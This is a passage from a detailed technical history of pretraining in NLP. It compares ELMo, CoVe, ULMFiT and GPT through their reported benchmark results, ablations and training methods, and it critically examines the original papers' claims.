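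The task network then receives the ELMo vector joined to its usual word vector. On SNLI and SQuAD, Peters and colleagues also added ELMo vectors to the output of the task network's first recurrent layer. This second addition raised development scores by 0.6 points on SNLI and 0.5 on SQuAD.

### What ELMo added

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to an existing network for each of six tasks. Three of the tasks were not described earlier: semantic role labelling (identifying who did what to whom in a sentence), coreference resolution (identifying which phrases refer to the same person or thing) and named entity recognition (finding names). The networks already used pretrained word vectors, so the gains from ELMo come on top of those described in the previous section. The table gives test scores, with accuracy for SNLI and SST-5 and F1 for the rest.

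| Test | Without ELMo | With ELMo | Points gained | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.1 | 85.8 | 4.7 | 24.9% |
| SNLI | 88.0 | 88.7 | 0.7 | 5.8% |
| SST-5 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 3.3 | 6.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.4 | 84.6 | 3.2 | 17.2% |
| Coreference resolution | 67.2 | 70.4 | 3.2 | 9.8% |
| Named entity recognition | 90.15 | 92.22 | 2.1 | 21% |

The SNLI, SST-5 and name-finding results are averages over five training runs. The standard deviation was 0.17 points on SNLI and 0.5 on SST-5, so both gains are larger than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GLUE's baseline networks, where ELMo consistently beat both GloVe and CoVe, while CoVe had mixed effects.

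ELMo added 4.7 points on SQuAD, while CoVe added 1.8 to a network with character features. ELMo's baseline also had character features and was a stronger network, so the larger gain is unlikely to come from an easier starting point. The two gains come from different experiments, though, with different task networks, and CoVe's was measured on the validation set.

Before freezing ELMo's language models, Peters and colleagues usually adapted them to the task with one pass through its training text, with the labels removed. On SNLI this cut perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words at each position, from 72.1 to 16.8, and raised development accuracy from 88.9% to 89.5%. Without ELMo the same network scored 88.1%, so 0.6 points of the 1.4-point development gain came from adapting to SNLI's text. On sentiment the extra pass made almost no difference to accuracy.

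Part of ELMo's small gain on SNLI came from continuing to train the language model, which ULMFiT and GPT soon did much more thoroughly.

### All the layers or only the top one?

The development scores reported by Peters and colleagues suggest that access to the network's inner layers matters less than their word "crucial" implies. The table gives the score without ELMo and the points each further step adds.

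| Test | No ELMo | Adding the top layer | Averaging all layers instead | Learning the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.8 | +3.9 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| SNLI | 88.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.6 | +2.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

ELMo's top layer alone gives 3.9 of the 4.4 points gained on SQuAD, 1.0 of 1.4 on SNLI, and 2.5 of 3.2 on semantic role labelling. Using all the layers adds another 0.4 to 0.7 points, a worthwhile improvement for almost no extra computation, but most of the gain comes from having contextual vectors at all.

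In both ELMo and CoVe, the second layer captured word sense better and the first layer captured part of speech better. To test word sense, Peters and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the occurrences of each sense in a labelled collection, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. ELMo's second LSTM layer scored 69.0 F1 and its first scored 67.4, compared with 65.9 for always picking the first sense in the dictionary and 70.1 for the best specialized system. CoVe's second layer scored 64.7 and its first scored 59.4. To test syntax, they trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech. Accuracy was 97.3% with ELMo's first layer and 96.8% with its second, and 93.3% and 92.8% with CoVe's.

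At least for part of speech, some of the difference between lower and higher layers does not come from learning, though the usual summary is that lower layers learn syntax and higher layers learn meaning. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) ran a similar test on LSTMs with random weights and found that the lower layer still did better, at 93.7% against 90.5%. In an untrained network, the lower layer keeps more information about the word itself and its immediate neighbours, which is often enough to guess the part of speech. In the paper's trained language models, the two layers did about equally well.

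### Why did SQuAD gain so much more than SNLI?

ELMo removed about a quarter of the errors on SQuAD but only 6% on SNLI. The largest CoVe removed 15% and 2%. GloVe had removed about 30% of the errors on both tests when it replaced random vectors. SNLI networks therefore gained about as much as SQuAD networks from vectors that capture a word's usual meaning, but much less from contextual vectors.

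One reason may be that SNLI had less room for improvement. ESIM scored 88.0% before Peters and colleagues added ELMo, and a single worker's label matches the gold label only 89.0% of the time. Some of the remaining errors are probably on pairs that people disagree about, and better word vectors can't do much about those. ELMo closed 70% of the gap to the human estimate on SNLI and 47% on SQuAD, so by this measure it helped more on SNLI, although the gap there was only one point.

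The amount of labelled data probably matters too. SNLI has half a million training examples, about six times as many as SQuAD, so a task network can learn much of what it needs about context on its own. Peters and colleagues tested this by training on between 0.1% and 100% of the data for SNLI and for semantic role labelling, and ELMo helped most when there was least data. For semantic role labelling, a network with ELMo and 1% of the training set did about as well as one without ELMo and 10% of it. ELMo also saved training time. The network without it reached its best score after 486 passes through the data, and the network with it beat that score by the tenth pass.

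The texts also differ, since SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs contain many names and technical terms, while SNLI's captions use everyday words. In McCann and colleagues' experiments, character features added 2.1 points on SQuAD and nothing on SNLI, which suggests that unfamiliar words were a much bigger problem on SQuAD. ELMo builds its word vectors from characters, so it could help with the same problem. But this can't be the main explanation for its gain, because the SQuAD baseline already had character features.

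A SQuAD system has to score every word in its context as a possible start or end of the answer, while an SNLI system gives one label to a whole pair of sentences. Better word vectors therefore plausibly help more on SQuAD.

Only the effect of data has been tested on its own, so it's hard to say how much each reason contributes. The SST-5 result is a reason not to rely on any one of them. SST-5 has few labelled sentences, which should favour pretraining, but ELMo removed only 6.8% of the errors there, perhaps because people's ratings of the same sentence differ so much.

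### Is language modelling a better source than translation?

SST-5 also provides the most direct published comparison between ELMo and CoVe. Peters and colleagues used nearly the same task network as McCann and colleagues, replaced CoVe with ELMo, and scored 54.7% against CoVe's 53.7%. The one-point difference is about 22 of the 2,210 test sentences. It is some evidence that ELMo was the better package. It says little about whether language modelling teaches a network more than translation does, because so much else differs:

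- ELMo's language models had LSTM layers with 4,096 units, against 300 per direction in CoVe's encoder.
- ELMo's training text had about 30 million English sentences, and CoVe's had about 7 million sentence pairs.
- ELMo used all its layers and fed them into the task network in two places, while CoVe used only its top layer, in one place.
- Peters and colleagues replaced the task network's final layers, because the original design did much worse in their own implementation.

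They also tried CoVe in their own networks for other tasks, which removes the last of these differences. On SNLI's development set, averaging all layers gave 88.7% with CoVe and 89.3% with ELMo, against 88.1% with neither. The gap was wider on semantic role labelling, where CoVe scored 82.2 F1, ELMo 84.6 and the network with neither 81.6. But ELMo's best SNLI score without the extra pass through the captions was 88.9%, only 0.2 points above CoVe. Much of ELMo's lead on entailment may therefore have come from that pass and not from language modelling as such.

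Zhang and Bowman ran a much better controlled test. They trained a translation encoder and a pair of forward and backward language models on the same 5 million sentences, with LSTMs of the same total size, and then trained classifiers to predict grammatical labels from the frozen outputs. The language models scored 96.6% on part of speech and the translation encoder 96.0%. On supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it, the language models scored 92.6% and the translation encoder 92.2%. When the classifiers had only 1% of the labelled data, the gaps widened to 1.1 points on part of speech and 1.8 on supertags.

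Language models trained on only 1 million sentences still narrowly beat the translation encoder trained on 5 million, so encoders do seem to learn more syntax from language modelling than from translation. But with equal data and model size, the part-of-speech gap was 0.6 points, whereas Peters and colleagues had found a gap of 4.0 points between ELMo and CoVe. Zhang and Bowman used more powerful classifiers, which may have narrowed the gap they measured. Most of the remaining difference between the two results probably came from ELMo's size, training data and character-based input.

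Syntax is not the same as the tests that concern this history, and the next study covered those. Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018), in *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, pretrained the same BiLSTM on many different tasks, froze it, and trained task networks on top for all nine GLUE tasks. These are the average development scores:

| Pretraining | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 68.2 |
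| English–German translation | 68.1 |
| English–Russian translation | 68.4 |
| Skip-thought | 68.7 |
| MultiNLI | 69.1 |
| Language model, 4 million sentences | 70.1 |
| Language model, 30 million sentences | 70.4 |

Language modelling scored highest, and translation did no better than random weights. The language model trained on 4 million sentences had about as much text as the translation encoders, which trained on 3.2 to 3.4 million sentence pairs, so more data alone does not explain its lead of about two points. Repeating the random-weights run with different seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.4.

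Most of the language model's advantage came from one task, CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. Pretraining on 30 million sentences raised the CoLA score from 16.9 to 30.7, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.2 points gained on the average. The average gain on the other eight tasks was about 0.7 points, and the gain on MultiNLI was 0.3. This fits Zhang and Bowman's finding that language models are especially good at syntax.

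The random-weights baseline was also unusually strong. It used ELMo's pretrained character layer to represent words, and the task networks received those word vectors directly as well as through the BiLSTM. The study therefore measures what pretraining a sentence encoder adds to good word vectors, which was usually not much for frozen encoders of this kind. Wang, Hula and colleagues described the random baselines as "worryingly strong", although they did little tuning and warned that this made poor results hard to diagnose.

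Translation did better as an addition to language modelling. Wang, Hula and colleagues put a new BiLSTM on top of the full ELMo. The average score was 72.1 when they trained the BiLSTM on English–German translation, 70.5 when it had random weights, and 70.4 when they trained it on English–Russian, so only the English–German training helped.

A more recent study found conditions in which pretraining on translation works better. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, trained five Transformers on the same text in six languages. Two had an encoder and a decoder, like the system behind CoVe. One of these learned to translate, and the other to restore corrupted text. The translation model scored higher than the restoring model on every task and in every language.

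The translation model also beat the Transformers without a separate decoder, including one trained to predict the next word, like GPT, and one trained to fill in hidden words, like BERT. On English entailment with frozen parameters, the translation model scored 60.5%, the hidden-word model 45.6% and the next-word model 42.3%. After fine-tuning, the translation model's lead over the hidden-word model shrank from 15 points to under three. Translation training showed no clear advantage when a single-stack Transformer learned to write a sentence followed by its translation, so the benefit seems to depend on the network's design.

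Li and colleagues call their evidence tentative because they trained each model only once and the models were small. Their best entailment score, 62.0%, was well below the 72.2% that ESIM reached in 2017 on MultiNLI, the source of the English test. Still, their results make ELMo's lead over CoVe weaker evidence that translation is a poor source for transfer learning.

Language modelling's clearest advantage is that it can use any text, whereas a translation encoder needs sentences that people have already translated. Wang, Hula and colleagues found that scores were still rising as they gave their language models more text.

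## What changed when the pretrained language model itself was fine-tuned?

With CoVe and ELMo, researchers still had to design and train a separate network for each task. Fine-tuning the pretrained language model itself removed that need, because they only had to add one or two small layers to produce the answer. In the ULMFiT paper's controlled experiments, fine-tuning produced 21–57% fewer errors than training the same network from scratch. In the GPT paper's controlled experiments, pretraining raised the average score over eight tasks from 59.9 to 74.7.

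### The first attempt, in 2015

Researchers were fine-tuning language models before 2018. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained LSTMs on unlabelled text in two ways. One was ordinary language modelling. The other, which they called a sequence autoencoder, trained the LSTM to process a whole text and then reproduce it from its final state. They then copied the word vectors and LSTM weights into a classifier and trained all of it on labelled documents. Most of the pretraining used the task's own text. IMDb, for example, has 50,000 unlabelled film reviews in addition to its 25,000 labelled ones.

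The table gives their test error rates, so lower is better. Rotten Tomatoes is an older set of 10,662 short film reviews, 20 Newsgroups contains emails labeled by topic, and DBpedia contains Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories. For DBpedia, the LSTM processed the text one character at a time.

| Starting point | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | 20 Newsgroups | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50 | 20.3 | 18.0 | 13.64 |
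| word2vec vectors only | 10.00 | 20.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Language model | 7.64 | 21.7 | 15.3 | 1.50 |
| Sequence autoencoder | 7.24 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 2.34 |

On IMDb, word vectors removed 26% of the errors and a pretrained language model removed 43%. (The paper's table lists the language model's error as 7.64%, the figure later work quotes, but its text gives 8.98%.) Part of this gain came from making training work. Without pretraining, the IMDb network's training broke down when Dai and Le made it larger or let it learn from longer stretches of text. With the autoencoder's weights, neither change made much difference. DBpedia is an even clearer case. Pretraining cut the error from 13.64% to 1.50%, but an LSTM without pretraining reached 1.32% when it was trained to predict the label at every step and not only at the end.

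The method's main weakness was overfitting on small datasets such as Rotten Tomatoes. The pretrained networks overfitted it badly, and neither kind of pretraining on its own text helped. Pretraining the autoencoder on IMDb reviews as well reduced the error to 18.6%, and using 7.9 million Amazon film reviews reduced it to 16.7%. Word vectors trained on Amazon reviews did much worse, at 23.3%, so the benefit came from transferring the LSTM and not just from seeing more words about films.

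The ULMFiT paper later criticized Dai and Le's method for needing millions of documents from the same domain to perform well. This criticism is fair for Rotten Tomatoes, but on IMDb the task's own reviews were enough for good performance. The evaluation was also limited in scope, since every language test involved classifying single documents.

Even so, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) started their networks from a language model in the same way in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, and found it very effective on every dataset they tried. Their system was still tied for the best IMDb score when ULMFiT appeared.

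### ULMFiT's three stages

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that fine-tuning language models was a sound idea but that researchers hadn't known how to train them. A language model quickly overfits a small dataset. It can also lose what it learned in pretraining within a few passes through the new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method, ULMFiT, tries to prevent both by training in three stages.

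1. The language model trains on general text, 103 million words from 28,595 Wikipedia articles. It is an LSTM with three layers of 1,150 units and no attention. Its training relies on carefully tuned dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it can't depend too much on any of them.
2. The same model continues as a language model on the text of the task, ignoring the labels. This adapts it to film reviews, say, or to short questions.
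3. Two new layers on top turn the model into a classifier, and training on the labelled examples adjusts the whole network.

The classifier does not rely only on the LSTM's last output, because a few decisive words can occur anywhere in a long review. Its input joins the last output h_T to the largest and the average value of each number over the outputs H of all the words that fit in memory:

h_c = [h_T, maxpool(H), meanpool(H)]

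Howard and Ruder added three techniques to the training. The first, discriminative fine-tuning, gives each layer its own learning rate. If θₗ stands for the weights of layer l and J for the error that training reduces, one step is

θₗ ← θₗ − ηₗ ∇J(θₗ), with ηₗ₋₁ = ηₗ / 2.6

If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the layers below it get rates of about 0.0038, 0.0015 and 0.0006. Lower layers hold more general knowledge about language, so they should change less.

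The second technique changes the learning rate over time. The slanted triangular schedule raises it quickly, so that the weights move to a promising region, and then lowers it slowly while they settle. For training step t out of T,

cut = ⌊T · cut_frac⌋

p = t / cut, if t < cut

p = 1 − (t − cut) / (cut · (1/cut_frac − 1)), otherwise

ηₜ = η_max · (1 + p · (ratio − 1)) / ratio

Howard and Ruder generally used cut_frac = 0.1, ratio = 32 and η_max = 0.01. With these settings, the learning rate in a 1,000-step run rises from 0.0003 to 0.01 at step 100, then falls to about 0.005 by step 550 and back to 0.0003 by the end.

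Gradual unfreezing, the third technique, applies only to the classifier. At first only the top layer trains, for one epoch (one pass through the data). Then the next layer down joins it, and so on until the whole network is training. *FUN with Fisher* (2023) describes this as a general algorithm in which another layer joins every k steps and no layer is frozen again.

### ULMFiT's error rates

Howard and Ruder compared ULMFiT with the best earlier result on each of six classification datasets. AG contains news stories in four topics, and Yelp contains customer reviews. The figures are test error rates.

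| Test | Labelled examples | Best earlier system | ULMFiT | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 25,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22.0% |
| TREC, 6 classes | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 7.7% |
| AG | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 | 23.7% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| Yelp, 2 classes | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 | 18.2% |
| Yelp, 5 classes | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 | 2.0% |

In the ULMFiT abstract, Howard and Ruder claim an error reduction of 18–24% on "the majority of datasets", but this is true of only three of the six. The difference on TREC is one or two questions out of 500, which they say isn't statistically significant.

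These comparisons are also not controlled. ULMFiT's scores average the predictions of two models, one trained on text running forwards and one on text running backwards. On IMDb, the forward model alone had an error rate of 5.30%, which is 10% lower than the earlier best, while the averaged pair's was 22% lower. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (Shleifer, 2019) reran the published code and got 5.32% for the forward model, 7.38% for the backward model and 5.14% for the two together. The forward result therefore looks reliable, but the last half-point or so of the reported improvement may be hard to reproduce.

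One of the two systems behind the 5.9%, by Miyato and colleagues, already started from a pretrained language model. Howard and Ruder were therefore measuring an improvement in fine-tuning, not the whole gain from it.

### Which parts of ULMFiT mattered?

Their own experiments are more useful for that. They held back 10% of the training data from three of the datasets for validation, used only the forward model, and removed or replaced one part at a time. The first table gives validation error rates for changes to the two stages before the classifier.

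| Change to ULMFiT | IMDb | TREC | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No pretraining on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| No language modelling on the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
| The same, but with ordinary training in stage 2 | 5.86 | 6.54 | 5.61 |
| Language model without dropout | 5.98 | 7.41 | 5.76 |

The fourth row keeps the second stage but leaves out the discriminative rates and the slanted schedule there.

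Pretraining on Wikipedia nearly halved the errors on TREC, which has only 5,500 short questions, but cut them by only 11% on IMDb and 3% on AG. Skipping the second stage did more harm than skipping Wikipedia on the two larger sets, and less harm on TREC. A large dataset seems to contain enough text for a language model to learn most of what the classifier needs, as Dai and Le had found on IMDb, while a small one needs text from elsewhere. Pretraining on that outside text was ULMFiT's main addition to the 2015 method.

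The second table shows what happened when Howard and Ruder changed how the classifier was trained in the third stage.

| Training of the classifier | IMDb | TREC | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Top layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| All layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| All layers, discriminative rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
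| Unfreezing and discriminative rates | 5.39 | 5.86 | 6.04 |
| Unfreezing and slanted schedule | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three techniques | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Plain fine-tuning of all layers at once gives 62% of the total gain over training from scratch on IMDb, 85% on TREC and 70% on AG. The three techniques supply the rest, though even plain fine-tuning started from a language model that had been adapted well in stage two. Howard and Ruder were only partly right, because training technique mattered a good deal but most of the gain came from starting with a language model.

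The slanted schedule helped the most of the three techniques. It cut the IMDb error by 1.33 points when added to gradual unfreezing, and by 0.39 when added to both other techniques. Discriminative rates helped a lot on IMDb without the schedule, but with it they only cut the error from 5.04% to 5.00%, a difference of one review out of 2,500. Gradual unfreezing by itself made no difference on TREC or AG. The table doesn't show what unfreezing adds to the other two techniques, because it has no run that combines those two without unfreezing.

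Gradual unfreezing has had mixed results since. Google's T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reports that it lowered all seven measured scores by 0.3 to 1.7 points, though it made fine-tuning somewhat faster. But *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) still describes it as proven effective in several kinds of transfer learning. It may matter more for LSTMs, which are harder to fine-tune, than for Transformers.

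### Does it work with few labels?

Fine-tuning should help most when labels are scarce. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 10 times as many for IMDb and 20 times as many for AG. When ULMFiT also used the rest of the task's text without labels in stage two (50,000 IMDb reviews or 100,000 AG stories), it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled examples for IMDb and 50 times as many for AG.

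Training a neural network from scratch on a few hundred examples works badly, however, so it is an easy baseline to beat. In *Low-Shot Classification*, Usherwood and Smit (2019) thought the fair baselines were older methods such as naive Bayes and support vector machines, which cope better with little data. They trained each method to sort Amazon reviews as negative, neutral or positive.

| Labelled examples per class | ULMFiT | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine | BERT |
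|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.0 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 59.5 |
| 300 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 53.4 | 62.1 |
| 1,000 | 56.6 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 63.3 |

Guessing would score about 33%, and ULMFiT trailed both older methods at every size, as it did on Twitter messages. To show the worst case, Usherwood and Smit gave it no unlabelled text beyond the training examples, which removes much of the benefit of its second stage. Shleifer also left out the unlabelled reviews in small-data tests on IMDb, where guessing scores 50%, and ULMFiT still reached 72.5% accuracy with 50 labelled reviews and 88.2% with 1,000. The results were significantly worse without the Wikipedia pretraining. Pretraining clearly helps ULMFiT when labels are few, but that doesn't show it was the best choice in those cases.

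Howard and Ruder did not test entailment or reading comprehension. They suggested that tasks with "more complex interactions" between texts might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune. Their LSTM classifier takes one document as input and has no obvious way to accept a second.

### How GPT used one network for every task

In June 2018 OpenAI presented GPT as building on Dai and Le's work and extending ULMFiT beyond document classification. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a Transformer and found a way to feed it sentence pairs and multiple-choice questions without changing its design.

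GPT splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token in a table Wₑ and adds another vector, from W_p, for the token's position. Twelve Transformer layers then process the result in turn. For a sequence of tokens U,

h₀ = UWₑ + W_p

hₗ = transformer_block(hₗ₋₁), for l = 1, …, 12

P(next token) = softmax(h₁₂Wₑᵀ)

Each token is represented by 768 numbers, and the last line uses the table Wₑ again to turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. No token can attend to later ones, because the model could then simply look up the word it is supposed to predict. Pretraining adjusts all the weights to maximise

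L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Training sequences had 512 tokens. The text came from BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished novels and other books. ELMo's training text was about the same size, but its sentences had been shuffled. Radford and colleagues wanted long continuous passages so that the model would have to learn how later sentences depend on earlier ones.

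For a labelled task, they take the last layer's vector hₘ for the final token and add one new matrix W_y:

P(y | x₁, …, xₘ) = softmax(hₘW_y)

They use the final token because it is the only one that can attend to the whole input. The task's own objective is the log probability of the correct labels, L₂ = Σ log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ). Fine-tuning maximises this together with the language modelling objective on the same text:

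L₃ = L₂ + λL₁, with λ = 0.5

GPT kept learning to predict the words in a task's text while it learned the task itself. ULMFiT trained on the text first and the task second, and ELMo's extra pass through SNLI's captions also adapted its language model to the task's text. Three passes through the labelled data were enough for GPT on most tasks.

The remaining problem was the shape of the input. Radford and colleagues turned every task into one or more plain sequences:

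- For entailment, the sequence is a start marker, the first sentence, a delimiter, the second sentence and an end marker.
- For similarity, neither sentence naturally comes first, so GPT processes both orders separately and adds the two final vectors before the output layer.
- For multiple choice, there is one sequence per option. It contains the passage, the question, a delimiter and that option. GPT scores each sequence separately, and a softmax over the scores gives the probability of each option.

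The question in RACE about why a girl handed a letter back becomes four sequences with the same story and question, each ending in a different answer. Every token of the answer can attend to every token of the story, so the model needs no component for comparing the two.

Fine-tuning GPT for entailment with three labels adds only 2,304 weights in the output layer W_y and a 768-weight embedding for each of the three marker tokens. GPT set new best scores on nine of the twelve datasets that Radford and colleagues tried.

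### What pretraining added to GPT

To find out why, they trained three altered versions on eight GLUE tasks. One skipped pretraining, another replaced the Transformer with an LSTM, and the last dropped the language modelling objective during fine-tuning. MRPC and QQP ask whether two sentences mean the same, STS-B asks how similar they are, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations multiplied by 100, MRPC and QQP scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

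| Task | Full GPT | No pretraining | LSTM instead | No language modelling in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 45.4 | 18.9 | 30.3 | 47.9 |
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | 82.3 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| STS-B | 82.0 | 30.9 | 71.8 | 83.2 |
| QQP | 70.3 | 65.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| MultiNLI | 81.8 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| QNLI | 88.1 | 71.2 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.4 |
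| Average | 74.7 | 59.9 | 69.1 | 75.0 |

Pretraining helped on every task and added 14.8 points to the average. The paper calls this a 14.8% decrease without pretraining, but it is a difference in points. About two thirds of the gain came from STS-B, which rose 51.1 points, and CoLA, which rose 26.5. The other six tasks rose 6.7 points on average. STS-B has only about 5,700 training examples, and a 12-layer Transformer that starts from random weights evidently learns little from so few. On MultiNLI, which has 393,000 examples, pretraining added 6.1 points and cut errors by 25%. On SST-2, it added 7.3 points and cut errors by 46%.

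Much of GPT's gain from pretraining was already available before 2018. The version without pretraining also lacked pretrained word vectors, so the 14.8 points include whatever word2vec or GloVe would have added. In four other networks, pretrained word vectors had added 3.1 to 4.8 points on SST-2. A similar gain here would account for roughly half of GPT's 7.3 points on that task. Radford and colleagues did not run a Transformer with only pretrained word vectors on all eight tasks, so the average can't be split this way.

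"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" tested how accuracy on MultiNLI and RACE changed with the number of pretrained layers copied. Copying only the token vectors improved accuracy, and each further layer improved it again, "up to 9% for full transfer on MultiNLI". That figure seems inconsistent with the 6.1 points in the table, unless it is a relative gain or comes from a different set of runs. With ELMo, by contrast, the top layer alone gave most of the benefit. But the two experiments test different things, because ELMo's top layer is computed from the layers below it, whereas a GPT with only six layers copied has six randomly initialized layers on top, which must learn from the labelled data.

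Radford and colleagues also tested the pretrained model without fine-tuning, using its predictions to do the tasks. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. For RACE, they chose the answer with the highest average log probability. The results of these makeshift methods improved steadily during pretraining, so the model was apparently learning some of what the tasks require just by learning to predict text.

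The combined objective didn't improve the average score, which rose slightly, from 74.7 to 75.0, when language modelling was left out of fine-tuning. Including language modelling raised scores on the three entailment tasks and QQP by 0.5 to 1.6 points and lowered them on the other four tasks by 0.7 to 2.6. Radford and colleagues concluded that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones don't, but RTE, the smallest of the eight, also benefited. They don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs. Wang, Hula and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.4 in the average score of their own GLUE networks, which is more than the 0.3-point difference here.

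### How much came from the Transformer?

The pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1, so replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average by 5.6 points, while removing pretraining lowered it by 14.8. Each drop comes from changing one part of the full model, so the two can't be treated as shares of GPT's gain. Separating the two effects would require a fourth version, an LSTM without pretraining, to show whether pretraining helps a Transformer more than it helps an LSTM.

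The relative gains from pretraining and from the Transformer also differ a great deal between tasks. On SST-2, where the input is one sentence, pretraining added 7.3 points and using a Transformer instead of an LSTM added 0.8. On MultiNLI, pretraining added 6.1 points and the Transformer added 8.1, so a Transformer without pretraining beat the pretrained LSTM.

One reason is that an LSTM has trouble comparing two texts. Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, fine-tuned ELMo's LSTMs on sentence pairs with and without an added attention mechanism linking the two sentences. Without it, the STS-B score fell from 80.2 to 38.5 and accuracy on SICK, the older entailment set, fell from 83.8% to 70.9%. A Transformer has attention in every layer, which is why a delimiter between the two texts was enough for GPT.

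However, the LSTM and the Transformer in GPT's comparison also differed in size. The LSTM had one layer of 2,048 units, and the Transformer had twelve layers. Radford and colleagues don't give the size of the LSTM's word vectors, but if it was 768, as in the Transformer, the LSTM layer had about 23 million weights and the Transformer's layers about 85 million. They also don't report how well the LSTM predicted text after pretraining. The 5.6-point difference therefore reflects both the type of network and its size.

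Two months later, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) came closer to an even comparison in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*. They trained several kinds of forward and backward language models on the same text, all about equally good at predicting words, and used their frozen outputs in place of GloVe vectors.

| Frozen features | Perplexity | Weights in contextual layers | MultiNLI (matched) | Semantic role labelling | Finding names |
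|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | – | 77.0 | 81.4 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, 2 layers | 39.7 | 76 million | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.7 |
| LSTM, 4 layers | 37.5 | 151 million | 80.1 | 84.7 | 91.5 |
| Transformer, 6 layers | 40.7 | 38 million | 79.4 | 84.1 | 91.1 |

The LSTMs scored slightly higher on every task, though the Transformer had half as many weights as the smaller LSTM and its contextual layers ran three to five times as fast. So the Transformer has no advantage in accuracy when the language models are about equally good and the task network compares the sentences. GPT's lead over its LSTM must come from fine-tuning, where the model has to compare the sentences itself, or from GPT being the better language model.

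Later work on scaling suggests that the second reason was real. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and modern Transformers of many sizes on web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of skill at predicting words, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate a factor of about 77 at the amounts of computation typical of 2017. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. In both papers, the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a comparison between small models would probably have shown less of it.

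Gundlach and colleagues also found that one-layer LSTMs did better than two-layer ones at sizes up to about 20 million weights, so the single layer in GPT's LSTM may not have been the handicap it seems. The LSTM's smaller size, and the smaller amount of computation that probably went with it, matter more.

### Was fine-tuning better than frozen features?

The GPT paper did not test a frozen version of the model, and Howard and Ruder compared ULMFiT with CoVe only by using CoVe's published scores. Peters, Ruder and Smith compared frozen features with fine-tuning for both ELMo and BERT-base, the smaller BERT. With frozen features, they trained a task-specific network on top, such as ESIM for sentence pairs. For fine-tuning, they added as little as possible, though ELMo still needed attention between the sentences in each pair. Scores are F1 for finding names, correlations multiplied by 100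 for the two similarity tests, and accuracy for the rest.

| Test | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT-base, frozen | BERT-base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| MultiNLI | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| SICK, entailment | 86.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| SICK, similarity | 86.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| MRPC | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
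| STS-B | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

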